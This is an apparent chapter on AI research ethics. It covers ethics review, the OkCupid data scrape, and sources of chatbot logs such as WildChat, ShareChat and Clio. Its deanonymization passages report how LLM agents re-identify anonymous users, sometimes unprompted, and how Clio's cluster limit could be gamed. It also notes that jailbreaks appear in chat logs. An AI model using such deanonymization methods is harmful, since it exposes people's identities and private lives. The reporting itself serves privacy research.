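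A "No" can be more informative. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents in drug discovery, answered that experts had rated proposed molecules without knowing where they came from, and that this "carries no risk". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that two unpaid labmates assessed model outputs and that the authors thought formal review unnecessary. Neither study warrants convening a committee. Still, in both cases the researchers decided for themselves that they didn't need review, which federal advice on exemptions has long told investigators not to do. Labmates may also find it awkward to turn down a colleague, so even for studies like these, it would be worth getting a brief opinion from someone outside the project.

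A "Yes" doesn't always give readers something to check. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* names the university department whose committee approved its study of outside raters, but the committee doesn't issue approval numbers.

Conferences rarely check these answers. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS (2026) mostly read papers that the programme committee has flagged. Each reviewer reads up to five, and this year's main review period lasted two weeks in July. The reviewers advise on risks and suggest changes, but the programme committee makes the decision. NeurIPS says it rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds and has invited authors in such cases to revise and resubmit. It can also impose harsher penalties, including withdrawing a published paper and informing the authors' institutions.

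FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asks reviewers to consider whether researchers have treated human subjects or data annotators improperly. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for conferences on language AI, tell reviewers that a missing ethics section or a badly completed checklist doesn't justify a full ethics review. This is meant to save scarce reviewers for papers with a specific problem, but authors who overlooked a problem may not learn of it from the conference.

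### How many papers report approval

Very few AI papers used to mention ethics approval. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) covers 6,776 papers from three leading conferences on language AI between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 703 used crowdworkers, and only 14 of those (2%) mentioned an IRB's approval or an exemption. A separate count, cited in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), put the share at 0.8% of language AI papers. That lower figure is less worrying than it looks, since many of those papers involved no people. Both counts are old, and the crowdworker count stops in 2020, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors about ethics.

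Newer numbers are available from data visualisation, a neighbouring field. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) examined 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading conference in that field. Of the 189 that involved human participants, only 26 reported both informed consent and either ethics approval or an exemption, and only six of those 26 gave an approval number. The publisher, IEEE, requires authors to report review and consent or explain their absence, so by this count almost two-thirds of all 255 papers broke its rules.

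None of this shows that researchers skipped review. Besançon and Isenberg stress that many visualisation studies carry minimal risk and that some countries give such work blanket approval. When publishers and institutions investigated some of Besançon's own papers, they found that he had followed whatever procedures existed at the time but had not reported them.

A reported approval can also mislead. Besançon and other researchers had earlier examined papers from a French medical research institute and found the same approval number in more than 248 of them, which covered different populations and countries. So the counts are good evidence that readers usually can't tell whether anyone reviewed a study, but they are a poor way to estimate how many studies went without review.

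### Harms that a board may not weigh

A review board has to leave some harms out of its decision, even when the application is complete and honest. Section 46.111 of the Common Rule instructs boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

Suppose a team asks volunteers to argue with a chatbot about immigration to find which instructions make it most persuasive. The board can consider whether the conversations will upset the volunteers, whether their political views might leak, and whether the experiment might permanently change those views. But it can't take into account the risk that a political campaign will copy the instructions from the published paper and use them on a million voters.

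A decent reason for this limit is that review boards are bad at predicting what society will do with a finding. A board that could veto research over its political consequences might also block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the likely answer. That worry makes sense for research that informs a public debate, where people can argue about the findings before acting on them. It is less convincing for research that produces a working tool. Anyone can use a persuasive set of instructions on the day the paper comes out, before the people they use it on have had a chance to object.

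The limit applies only to IRBs. Universities, funders and conferences can consider effects on society, and NeurIPS, in its code of ethics, asks authors to think about issues such as misuse, surveillance and deception. But authors address these issues after the work is finished, when they have strong reasons to want it published.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that Stanford University built to consider such effects earlier. Researchers who apply for a participating grant have to write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, including to particular groups, and what they will do about those risks. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and either accepts it or asks for changes. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the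 process.

The panel's review is in addition to the IRB's. For the immigration experiment, the IRB would still need to look at the consent form, while the panel might ask the team to keep the most persuasive instructions private or to test a defence alongside them.

In its first year, the panel worked with a large AI grant programme at Stanford and reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It followed up with the researchers on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Its most frequent concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, misuse and unrepresentative data.

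Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers. All 26 respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 15 (58%) thought it had influenced the design of their project. These results are encouraging for a compulsory process, but they don't show that the review prevented any harm, because the respondents judged their own projects and there was no comparison group of researchers who had applied without the extra step. A panel that approves every proposal may be good at improving them, or it may be reluctant to refuse colleagues.

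Reviewing a study before researchers have spent anything lets them change the plan easily, but they may not yet know which experiments they will run. An AI project can look quite different a year after the grant application. The process also depends on having a grant to withhold, so it can't cover companies that fund their own work.

### Would more review help?

The usual complaint about ethics review is that it is slow. If a board takes three months to approve a study of a particular chatbot, the company may have replaced the chatbot by then. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that waiting for approval can break the continuity of a project.

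Their survey suggests that ethics compliance holds researchers back less than lack of time, lack of funding or difficulty finding participants. It asked how much various barriers had affected respondents' research with people, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, difficulty finding participants 1.8 and ethics compliance 1.0. The cost of the research itself helps explain this. One interviewee gave up a study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, whereas another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000.

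Technical researchers rated ethics compliance 1.6 on average, while sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated it 0.67. The sociotechnical group does far more research with people, so the paperwork may get easier with practice. People who can't stand the paperwork may also choose technical research. The overall average of 1.0 probably understates the burden a little, because respondents may have counted time spent waiting for a board as lack of time. Most of the sample came through one conference, and company researchers were underrepresented.

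Critics also object that review is inconsistent. Besançon and Isenberg summarise earlier research in which committees' responses varied widely and seldom agreed. Committees may catch major ethical problems but are unlikely to notice flaws in a study's design. Such flaws are a moral problem as well as a scientific one, because a study that can't answer its question puts people at risk without any benefit.

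Showing that review protects anyone is harder still. Boards do change studies. In one case that Besançon and Isenberg cite, boards reviewing a clinical trial at several hospitals asked for changes to its logistics, procedures and consent forms. But such changes don't show that the boards prevented any injuries, because nobody can observe injuries that didn't happen. American boards had been working for about half a century when the GAO recommended, in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), that federal regulators look into ways of measuring whether boards protect people.

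The last objection, and the most awkward one for AI research, is that it is unfair for professors to need permission for studies that companies may run freely. Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that the public shares some of this inconsistency. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone without a test. If companies are criticized for running open experiments but not for quietly changing their products, they will learn to keep quiet. Stricter review of whatever they publish could make that worse.

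Defenders of review can use most of these points to support their own case. If boards are slow and inconsistent, that is a reason to train some of them in AI and send them the AI studies. The gap between the rules for professors and companies is as good a reason to review companies as to exempt professors. And if the duty to have a study reviewed begins when the experiment does, whether or not anyone publishes it, a company gains nothing by hiding the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give reason to think that companies would bury inconvenient findings under any rules, so lenient rules may not make them much more open.

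Defenders also argue, more simply, that people are poor judges of their own projects. A researcher who has spent a year building an experiment wants it to be harmless, and so do the colleagues who helped. An outside reviewer needs the power to say no, but doesn't have to be wiser than the researchers to be useful. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make this point about military uses of AI in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, arguing that documenting ethical concerns can become a substitute for acting on them. A checklist that researchers fill in after the experiment is open to the same criticism.

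The best argument for more review therefore applies only to some studies. If two labmates are scoring a model's answers, a short email to someone outside the project is enough. A study that changes a chatbot's personality for a month to see whether lonely users become attached to it needs a reviewer who can stop the study before it starts. Studies like this are currently the least likely to have such a reviewer.

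## Using scraped posts and profiles

Scraping means using a program to save information from many web pages. In May 2016 two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard of Aarhus University and Julius Bjerrekær of Aalborg University, published scraped data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. Nobody had reviewed the project, and the students had not asked the company or the users for permission.

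### The OkCupid release

The scraper ran from November 2014 to March 2015. It visited random profiles of people who had answered many of OkCupid's multiple-choice questions, according to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*. It saved each person's username, age, gender, location, sexual orientation and views on religion. It also saved their answers to the 2,600 most popular questions, including whether they took drugs, had been unfaithful or liked to be tied up during sex. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær put the file and a draft paper on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share data, and submitted the paper to a journal that Kirkegaard edited.

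When someone on Twitter asked Kirkegaard whether he had anonymised the data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." The file had no real names or photos, but it did have usernames. In their *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*, Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) explain that they had forgotten to scrape the text of people's profiles and needed the usernames to go back for it. They also thought usernames were worth studying, for instance to see whether people who put "hot" in their username consider themselves more attractive.

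Both students gave their university affiliations but described the work as private research, to which ethics review didn't apply. Their only legal advice came from a friend who had taken some business school classes.

The data stayed openly available for only a few days. Brian Nosek, director of the organisation that runs the Open Science Framework, gave Retraction Watch (2016) a timeline. His staff heard about the file on a Wednesday and asked Kirkegaard that evening to remove it or make it private. He put a password on it the next morning. The staff did a full review on Thursday and removed the file on Friday. A copyright claim from OkCupid arrived that evening, so they closed the rest of the project too. Kirkegaard blamed the copyright claim for the removal, but by Nosek's account the staff had removed the file before the claim arrived.

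By then people had downloaded it hundreds of times, according to The Mary Sue's *Scientists Just Leaked 70,000 OkCupid Profiles, On Purpose*. The journal published the paper in November 2016. The Danish data protection agency asked Kirkegaard some questions and dropped the case in July 2017, ten months before the GDPR took effect. At least one copy of the data was still public in 2021, when a repost offered 68,371 records "for educational purposes". It was unclear from the repost whether the records included the usernames.

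### Nine thousand right and a thousand wrong

Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in a tweet that he could link the sexual preferences in the file to the real names of more than 10,000 users, with about 90% accuracy. The easiest way would be to use a search engine to find people who had the same username on OkCupid and on a site that showed their real name. The Daily Dot reported that Weingart told such people he now knew their "sexual preferences & kinks".

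Suppose Weingart had put names to 10,000 records, about 15% of the file. At 90% accuracy, he would have named about 9,000 people correctly and 1,000 wrongly. An employer or a relative could then look up whether any of the 9,000 had cheated on a partner. The other 1,000 people, who may never have used OkCupid, would have a stranger's sexual history attached to their names and would find it hard to prove that the record wasn't theirs. A more accurate attacker would harm fewer misidentified people but more correctly identified ones.

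This was a rough estimate that Weingart didn't test, and it was soon overstated. The security company Kaspersky quoted the tweet on its blog but described it as covering about 90% of all the users, which would be more than 60,000 people.

### Testing the "already public" argument

The claim that the OkCupid data was already public is only partly true. Hackett (2016) explained in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* that anyone could find many of the profiles through Google, but only logged-in users who had answered a question themselves could see other people's answers to it.

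Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær had a reasonable reply to this. Accounts were free, OkCupid's terms warned that anything users submitted might become public, and users could mark any answer as private, which hid it from the scraper. The two compared their work to taking pictures in a regular pub.

A user who answers a question on a dating site hasn't agreed to have that answer combined with 2,600 others in a searchable file. Deleting the profile later doesn't remove the answer from copies that strangers have downloaded. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær replied that the Internet Archive preserves old web pages anyway. This argument is weaker for the answers than for the profiles, because web archives generally can't copy pages that require a login.

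Their reasons for leaving out the photos also count against publishing the usernames, because a reused username is even easier to match than a face. They worried that someone could use facial recognition to match every photo to a Facebook account, whereas identifying many users by hand would take too much work.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with the argument. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that people's information should move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it. To use an example from Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, most people don't mind a doctor sending their records to another doctor, but they would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are equally secret in both cases, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

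The theory describes any transfer of information in terms of its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. OkCupid users revealed their answers to other people looking for a partner, on condition that those people had answered the same questions. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær's release covered the same people and answers, but it changed the recipients to anyone with an internet connection and removed the condition.

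Such a change might still be acceptable if it served important moral values or the purposes of the setting. The information scholar Zimmer (2018) applied the theory to this case and concluded that the release brought no benefit to the users or to the site as a community. The benefit to science looks small too. Kirkegaard told Retraction Watch that none of the paper's findings were new, because he and Bjerrekær had chosen them to check that the data behaved as expected.

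People can apply the theory honestly and reach different answers, because they have to choose which familiar setting to compare a new practice with. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær chose a regular pub, while one of their critics compared the release to taking pictures in a swinger club. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, companies with good lawyers would usually win such arguments. A researcher who writes a project's only ethics statement has a similar advantage. So the theory is better for finding out what a study would change than for deciding whether the change is acceptable, and someone other than the researcher should check the comparison.

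### The best case for open use

Using public posts has a much better defence than the one Kirkegaard gave. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested language models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They took posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong, and checked whether the models excused posters whom the forum had blamed.

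The people who wrote those posts wanted strangers to read and judge them, so giving the posts to a model reveals little that wasn't already visible. The research is valuable because real quarrels are messier than invented ones and come with a human verdict. Asking everyone for consent isn't practical. Many people post such stories from accounts they never open again, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't.

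This is a good argument for reading and analysing public posts, but it doesn't justify republishing them with usernames attached. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær defended doing so in the draft paper, which Mic's *70,000 OkCupid Users’ Data Has Been Published* quotes. They complained that social scientists rarely share data and cited evidence that those who refuse make more statistical errors. But other scientists can check for errors if they get the data on request and under conditions, so it doesn't need to be public.

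The defence is also weaker for some kinds of page. On companion apps, users publicly describe the characters they have created, and a safety team might scrape these descriptions to count how many characters pose as romantic partners. Unlike the people on r/AmITheAsshole, these users aren't asking anyone to judge their lives, and their descriptions may reveal more about them than they realise. Conversations with the characters are even more private.

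### What social media users accept

Surveys can show what users expect, though not what researchers ought to do. In 2016 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users recruited through a site for paid online tasks. According to CU Boulder (2018), Fiesler's university, 62% didn't know that researchers sometimes used tweets. These were fairly active users, who had posted about 2,000 tweets on average.

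In one survey, 43% of respondents said researchers were not allowed to use tweets without permission. Of these, 61% thought that doing so would break ethical rules and 23% thought that Twitter's terms forbade it, according to The Business Times' *Study*. Yet only 20% of all respondents were generally uncomfortable with researchers using their tweets, according to KUNC, a Colorado radio station. It seems that many people expect researchers to ask permission but don't much mind the research itself.

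The sample was small and the survey is now ten years old. It described research on topics such as how people communicate and what moves the stock market. People who don't mind that may still object to a company testing its chatbot on their post about a divorce. The survey is also weak evidence of how people feel about research on dating profiles, which are more sensitive than most tweets. Still, the survey weakens the idea that people who post in public have knowingly agreed to take part in research.

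### Language models that name anonymous users

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær relied on how much work it takes to identify people by hand. In 2026, several teams showed that language models can do this work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%, the same as in Weingart's estimate. Its recall, the share of all the people that it named correctly, was 67%. On Weingart's figures, recall for the OkCupid file would have been about 13%.

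The team also built a cheaper method for large numbers of accounts. One model extracts revealing details from a person's posts, a search tool finds the accounts with the most similar details, and another model compares the most likely candidates and outputs a confidence level. The researchers can ignore matches below a chosen confidence level, which raises precision but lowers recall.

| Experiment by Lermen and colleagues | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
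|---|---|---|---|
| Naming Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Matching LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Matching the same person's posts on different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
| Naming scientists from interviews with names removed | 33 | 27% | 82% |

An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix data, had a recall of 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News results probably overstate the danger to an average user, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. Users of the film forums were much harder to match, since the models saw only what they had written about films. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users who had discussed a single film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

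The original Netflix attack used film ratings that the company had released without names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with AI agents. When given the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older method. In other tests, the agents sometimes identified people without being asked. A researcher who asks an agent only to summarize anonymous interviews could therefore end up with names.

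In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested fifteen set-ups of recent models on 822 invented interviews with real people who had identified themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The best models correctly named 47–48% of these people. An attacker who kept only a model's confident guesses would raise precision for the six best set-ups from 18–45% to 89–97%. Three models could name 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

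Removing names and other obvious identifiers did little to stop models from identifying people. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But models had already found the name in 37% of the cases where they withheld it.

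The figures are lower for ordinary participants. Wen and Li also looked at 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, and found matches they could verify for 43 of them (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic has the correct identities to check against, so the true share that a model could identify may be higher. Even at about 3%, a promise of anonymity is a poor one to make, because it fails for some participants and they don't know that they are the ones at risk.

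Many older consent forms and data releases promised that removing names would keep people anonymous. Researchers can no longer honestly promise that for text in which people describe their work or lives in detail. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent investigated. At that price, an attacker could try every record in the OkCupid file for roughly $70,000 to $270,000, or a single ex-partner's for a few dollars. It is also getting harder to argue that a person's identity isn't "readily" ascertainable, which is the Common Rule's test, when anyone can find it in minutes. Researchers could more honestly promise to remove names and limit who sees the data, while warning people that someone might still identify them.

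These experiments are AI safety research on scraped posts. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, who didn't try to identify any truly anonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit and kept their code and data private. But they tried to identify 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, and pointed out that an earlier paper had done something similar. That is a weak excuse, since an earlier attack is no substitute for the scientists' permission. The finding that people in a public dataset were at risk is a better reason, and they published no names.

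### From scraping to release

The early choices a researcher makes about using scraped posts matter most because they limit what can go wrong later. For example, a hypothetical team might want to build a suicide-risk benchmark from posts on a depression forum.

The team should first ask whether it needs real posts. Invented ones can be convincing. In a study by Wen and Li, 30 people who tried to tell synthetic interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But convincing text may still lack the odd, indirect ways in which people mention suicide, which the benchmark is supposed to test. The team could write most of the posts itself and use a few real ones, from people who agree, to check that the invented ones are realistic.

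A study that needs scraped posts should take as few as possible. The film-forum result suggests collecting one post per person rather than a whole posting history, and not recording which posts share an author. Researchers can also leave out usernames, dates and locations unless the test depends on them. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær did the opposite, and kept usernames partly so that they could collect more data later.

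A platform may block or sue a researcher who ignores its terms of service, and OkCupid complained that the 2016 release had broken its terms. But the terms are an agreement with the company, so obeying them doesn't mean the users have consented. Breaking them isn't always unethical either, since a platform could use its terms to keep out anyone studying the harm it does. A team that plans to break them should get legal advice and tell its reviewers.

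Quotations need care because a search engine can often trace an exact sentence to its author. Proferes and Fiesler advise researchers to ask permission where they reasonably can, remove identifying details from quoted tweets and avoid using deleted ones, according to a summary by the University of Kentucky, where Proferes worked. Researchers should paraphrase posts from a depression forum by default. But Zimmer warns against banning quotation completely, because some people write carefully for the public and deserve credit.

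Paraphrasing a post doesn't help if the facts in it still identify the person. A sentence about a left-handed vet who moved to a small island after a divorce is just as revealing when reworded. The team can change such details, but that may not be enough. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with false ones, the models' average accuracy fell by half, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether an AI agent can identify people in a dataset before releasing it. This is good advice if a review board approves the test first and the team doesn't send the posts to a company that will keep them.

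The team could then release the benchmark only to researchers who apply and agree not to identify anyone or share it. Such conditions help, but they aren't enough alone. In 2008 Harvard researchers released data from students' Facebook profiles after removing the names, and made other researchers accept terms of use. Critics still found the protection too weak, and the Harvard researchers took the data down.

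Last, people should be able to have their posts removed, but a team that has deleted every username can't tell whose post is whose. The team could keep a private list of links to the original posts, check it regularly, and drop any post that its author has deleted from the forum. Anyone who got hold of the list could identify everyone in the benchmark, so the team would have to guard it closely and should delete it once the project ends.

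### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Removing a post from a benchmark doesn't remove it from copies that other people have downloaded. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) tracks what happened to two collections of images of people that researchers had used to train and test recognition software. DukeMTMC came from videos recorded on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M was a set of face photographs released by Microsoft. Both went offline in April 2019, after critics objected to how the images had been collected and used.

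Researchers kept using both datasets. Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its offshoots. In papers from 2020 alone, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M. If the sample was typical, there were roughly 365 and 270 uses in the year after the datasets were taken down. In a separate post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they report at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

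Most of this use was through offshoots, such as cropped or cleaned versions of the images. Seven offshoots containing images from the originals were still available. There were also 20 online repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Deleting a person's photograph does not remove their face from a model that has already been trained on it. The original licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues first identified repeated that condition.

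Withdrawing the data may have made misuse easier, because the official copies of the licences disappeared along with the websites. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the review board's rules, but not on the dataset's page, which had stopped working. Researchers who found a copy could easily have missed that there was a problem with the data. Both teams could have left a notice on the original page explaining why they had withdrawn the data and asking people to stop using it, but neither did.

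## Using people's conversations with chatbots

Chat logs are some of the best evidence about how AI affects people, but they are riskier to collect and share than forum posts, which people write for others to read. People write to a chatbot to get an answer, often with no human reader in mind, and the company usually stores what they typed.

### Why safety researchers want chat logs

Researchers who invent their own test prompts have to guess how a lonely or confused person would write. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for messages that had drawn replies encouraging harmful intimacy or dependence. From these they built a test of 969 opening messages, about two thirds of them rewritten, and ran 26 recent models on it. When a user seemed to be treating the chatbot as a real person, the models failed to disclose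 that they were AI in 63% of checks.

Some harms develop over a long conversation, or over many. Huang and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. He first used it for homework and later began to confide in it. A log could reveal a change like that. They also cite research on users reporting psychological harm, which found that chatbots' claims of sentience were far more common in long conversations, a finding relevant to the study of delusions.

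Chat logs also contain misuse. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched for seven popular jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Only 211 users sent the most common one, a total of 3,903 times, and it worked 62% of the time.

### What people confide, and whom they describe

In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six AI developers' privacy policies, explains that a conversation can reveal more than a single fact because people also give the background. Someone who asks for help with an illness may reveal both that they have HIV and that they got it from injecting drugs.

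Users also write about people who haven't agreed to have their information used. A woman might paste in her brother's messages and ask whether he sounds suicidal. Her consent to publish the conversation wouldn't count as his. Redaction software also protects him less than it protects her, because even if it deletes his name, anyone who recognises her will know who "my brother" is. He can't ask for the conversation to be removed, because he doesn't know it exists.

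Someone whose private messages appear in another person's chatbot conversation might also be a human subject under the Common Rule, if researchers use private information about them and can readily identify them. The usual ways of collecting chat logs don't involve asking that person's permission. Researchers can at least drop conversations that contain other people's private messages when the research question doesn't require them.

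### Free access in exchange for publication

Researchers can get consent by setting up their own chatbot to collect conversations. In April 2023 Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots online that ran on OpenAI's models. Before typing anything, users had to accept an agreement that let the team use their data for research and product development, publish it, and keep it for as long as necessary. The team then asked them, in a second box, to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". By May 2024 the team had more than a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

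This is much clearer than most terms of service. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) relied on terms of use alone for a similar collection of a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models.

People can understand what they are consenting to and still not be entirely free to refuse. About 30% of WildChat's users had IP addresses in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so some of them may have had no other easy way to use it. That would be a mild form of the Belmont commission's worry about offers too good to refuse. The service also had no accounts, so the team couldn't reliably tell whether the person clicking "OK" was an adult.

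### Scraped share links

ChatGPT and other chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find such links for five chatbots. They saved 142,808 conversations, with an IRB's approval. The users had chosen to share their conversations but hadn't agreed to be in a dataset. Someone who makes a link to show a friend some medical advice may not expect an archive to record it or researchers to publish the conversation.

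Yan and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people who know that researchers are watching may behave better than they would in private, which could distort collections such as WildChat. But they also acknowledge that people tend to share conversations they are happy for others to see. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Share links are therefore likely to be a poor source for studying distress, which weakens the case for using them without asking the people who shared them.

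### Paid data donation

In a data donation, people choose to share their stored data for research. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, who had been paid by a data company to share them. The researchers received the histories without direct identifiers, restricted access to their own team and reported only aggregate results. These measures protect the donors, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the analysis against the conversations.

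Donors usually know more about the research than other users do, but they may not remember everything they are donating. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants exported their entire ChatGPT history. The consent form warned them that something in the conversations might breach their confidentiality. It gave them the right to withdraw at any time, but said the researchers couldn't delete a history after donation because they would keep no record of whose it was.

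Destroying that record protects donors if someone steals the data, but it takes away most of the value of a right to withdraw. It would be better to keep the record for a month and then destroy it. Donors should also be able to search their history and remove conversations before sending it.

### Companies' analysis of their own logs

Chatbot companies can study users' conversations without recruiting anyone, because they already have the logs. For its 2025 study of emotional use, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The survey respondents knew they were answering questions, but most of the other users whose conversations were analyzed had agreed only to the company's ordinary terms.

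*Clio* (2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without staff having to read them all. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, describes how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
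2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and removes any cluster with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
3. A model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 for a summary that contains names or locations to 5 for one with only general details.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that staff can browse them.

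If 400 people asked Claude how to hide their drinking from a partner, an Anthropic researcher might see a cluster labeled "concealing alcohol use from family" and its size, but not what any one person wrote.

Each safeguard makes it less likely that a reader will learn something about one person, but none rules it out. Three of the steps rely on models following instructions, and the model that grades the summaries may overlook the same details as the model that wrote them. The minimum cluster size can also fail, because someone with several accounts could write dozens of conversations resembling a target's and make the target's cluster large enough to keep. Clio doesn't offer the mathematical limit that differential privacy sets on how much any one person's data can change a published result.

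Clio also protects users' privacy only from people who read its output, since Anthropic still has the conversations. Because the system removes small clusters, it may miss a harm that affects only a few people in an unusual way. Outsiders can't look for such cases themselves or check that the summaries are fair.

When a company's chatbot logs can't be made public, researchers can sometimes repeat the study on public data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and ran the same analyses on WildChat, a public dataset. This check is imperfect because WildChat has different users and its later data contain suspicious spikes in traffic.

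| Route | What users know | What researchers work with | Who can check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot (WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M) | The team may publish their conversations | Full text, and in WildChat also coded IP addresses and rough locations | Anyone who accepts the licence |
| Share links (ShareChat) | Anyone with the link can read the conversation | Full text of what people chose to share | Anyone who accepts the licence |
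| Paid donation | The study's purpose, the data it needs and the main risk | Often a person's whole history, without direct identifiers | Usually only the research team |
| Company analysis (Clio, OpenAI's study) | The company's general terms | Summaries or scores from a very large number of conversations | Usually only the company |

### What redaction leaves behind

Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat in at least ten languages. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) later flagged conversations in WildChat that still contained personal or sensitive information. Chen (2026) reports in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* that the public version now leaves those conversations out.

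Yan and colleagues tested their redaction by having a second model check 1.3 million redacted messages. It flagged about 4.9% of them as possibly still containing personal information. When the team checked a sample of 50 flagged entries by hand, only 3.7% of the warnings were correct. If that sample was typical, about 2,300 of the flagged messages still contained personal details. The team then removed 8% of all messages, either for this reason or because the software didn't support their language. But nobody checked the messages that the second model hadn't flagged, so the number it missed is unknown.

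Redaction software isn't designed to remove sensitive subjects. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.93% of user messages in WildChat as sexual and 0.05%, or about 1,300 messages, as related to self-harm. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 863 conversations for self-harm. Zheng and colleagues found that the tool missed many harmful messages, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Even records without any text can reveal what someone talks about. Chen studied routers, programs that send each request to either a cheap or an expensive model depending on its content. In an exploratory test, an attacker saw only which model had handled each of a user's first 20 requests. Given one person who often asked medical questions and one who never did, the attacker could tell which was which about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

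### Consent drift

WildChat's users agreed that researchers could publish and study their conversations, but they couldn't know what the studies would be about. Consent drift happens when successive studies fit the wording of an old agreement but move further from what people had in mind when they accepted it.

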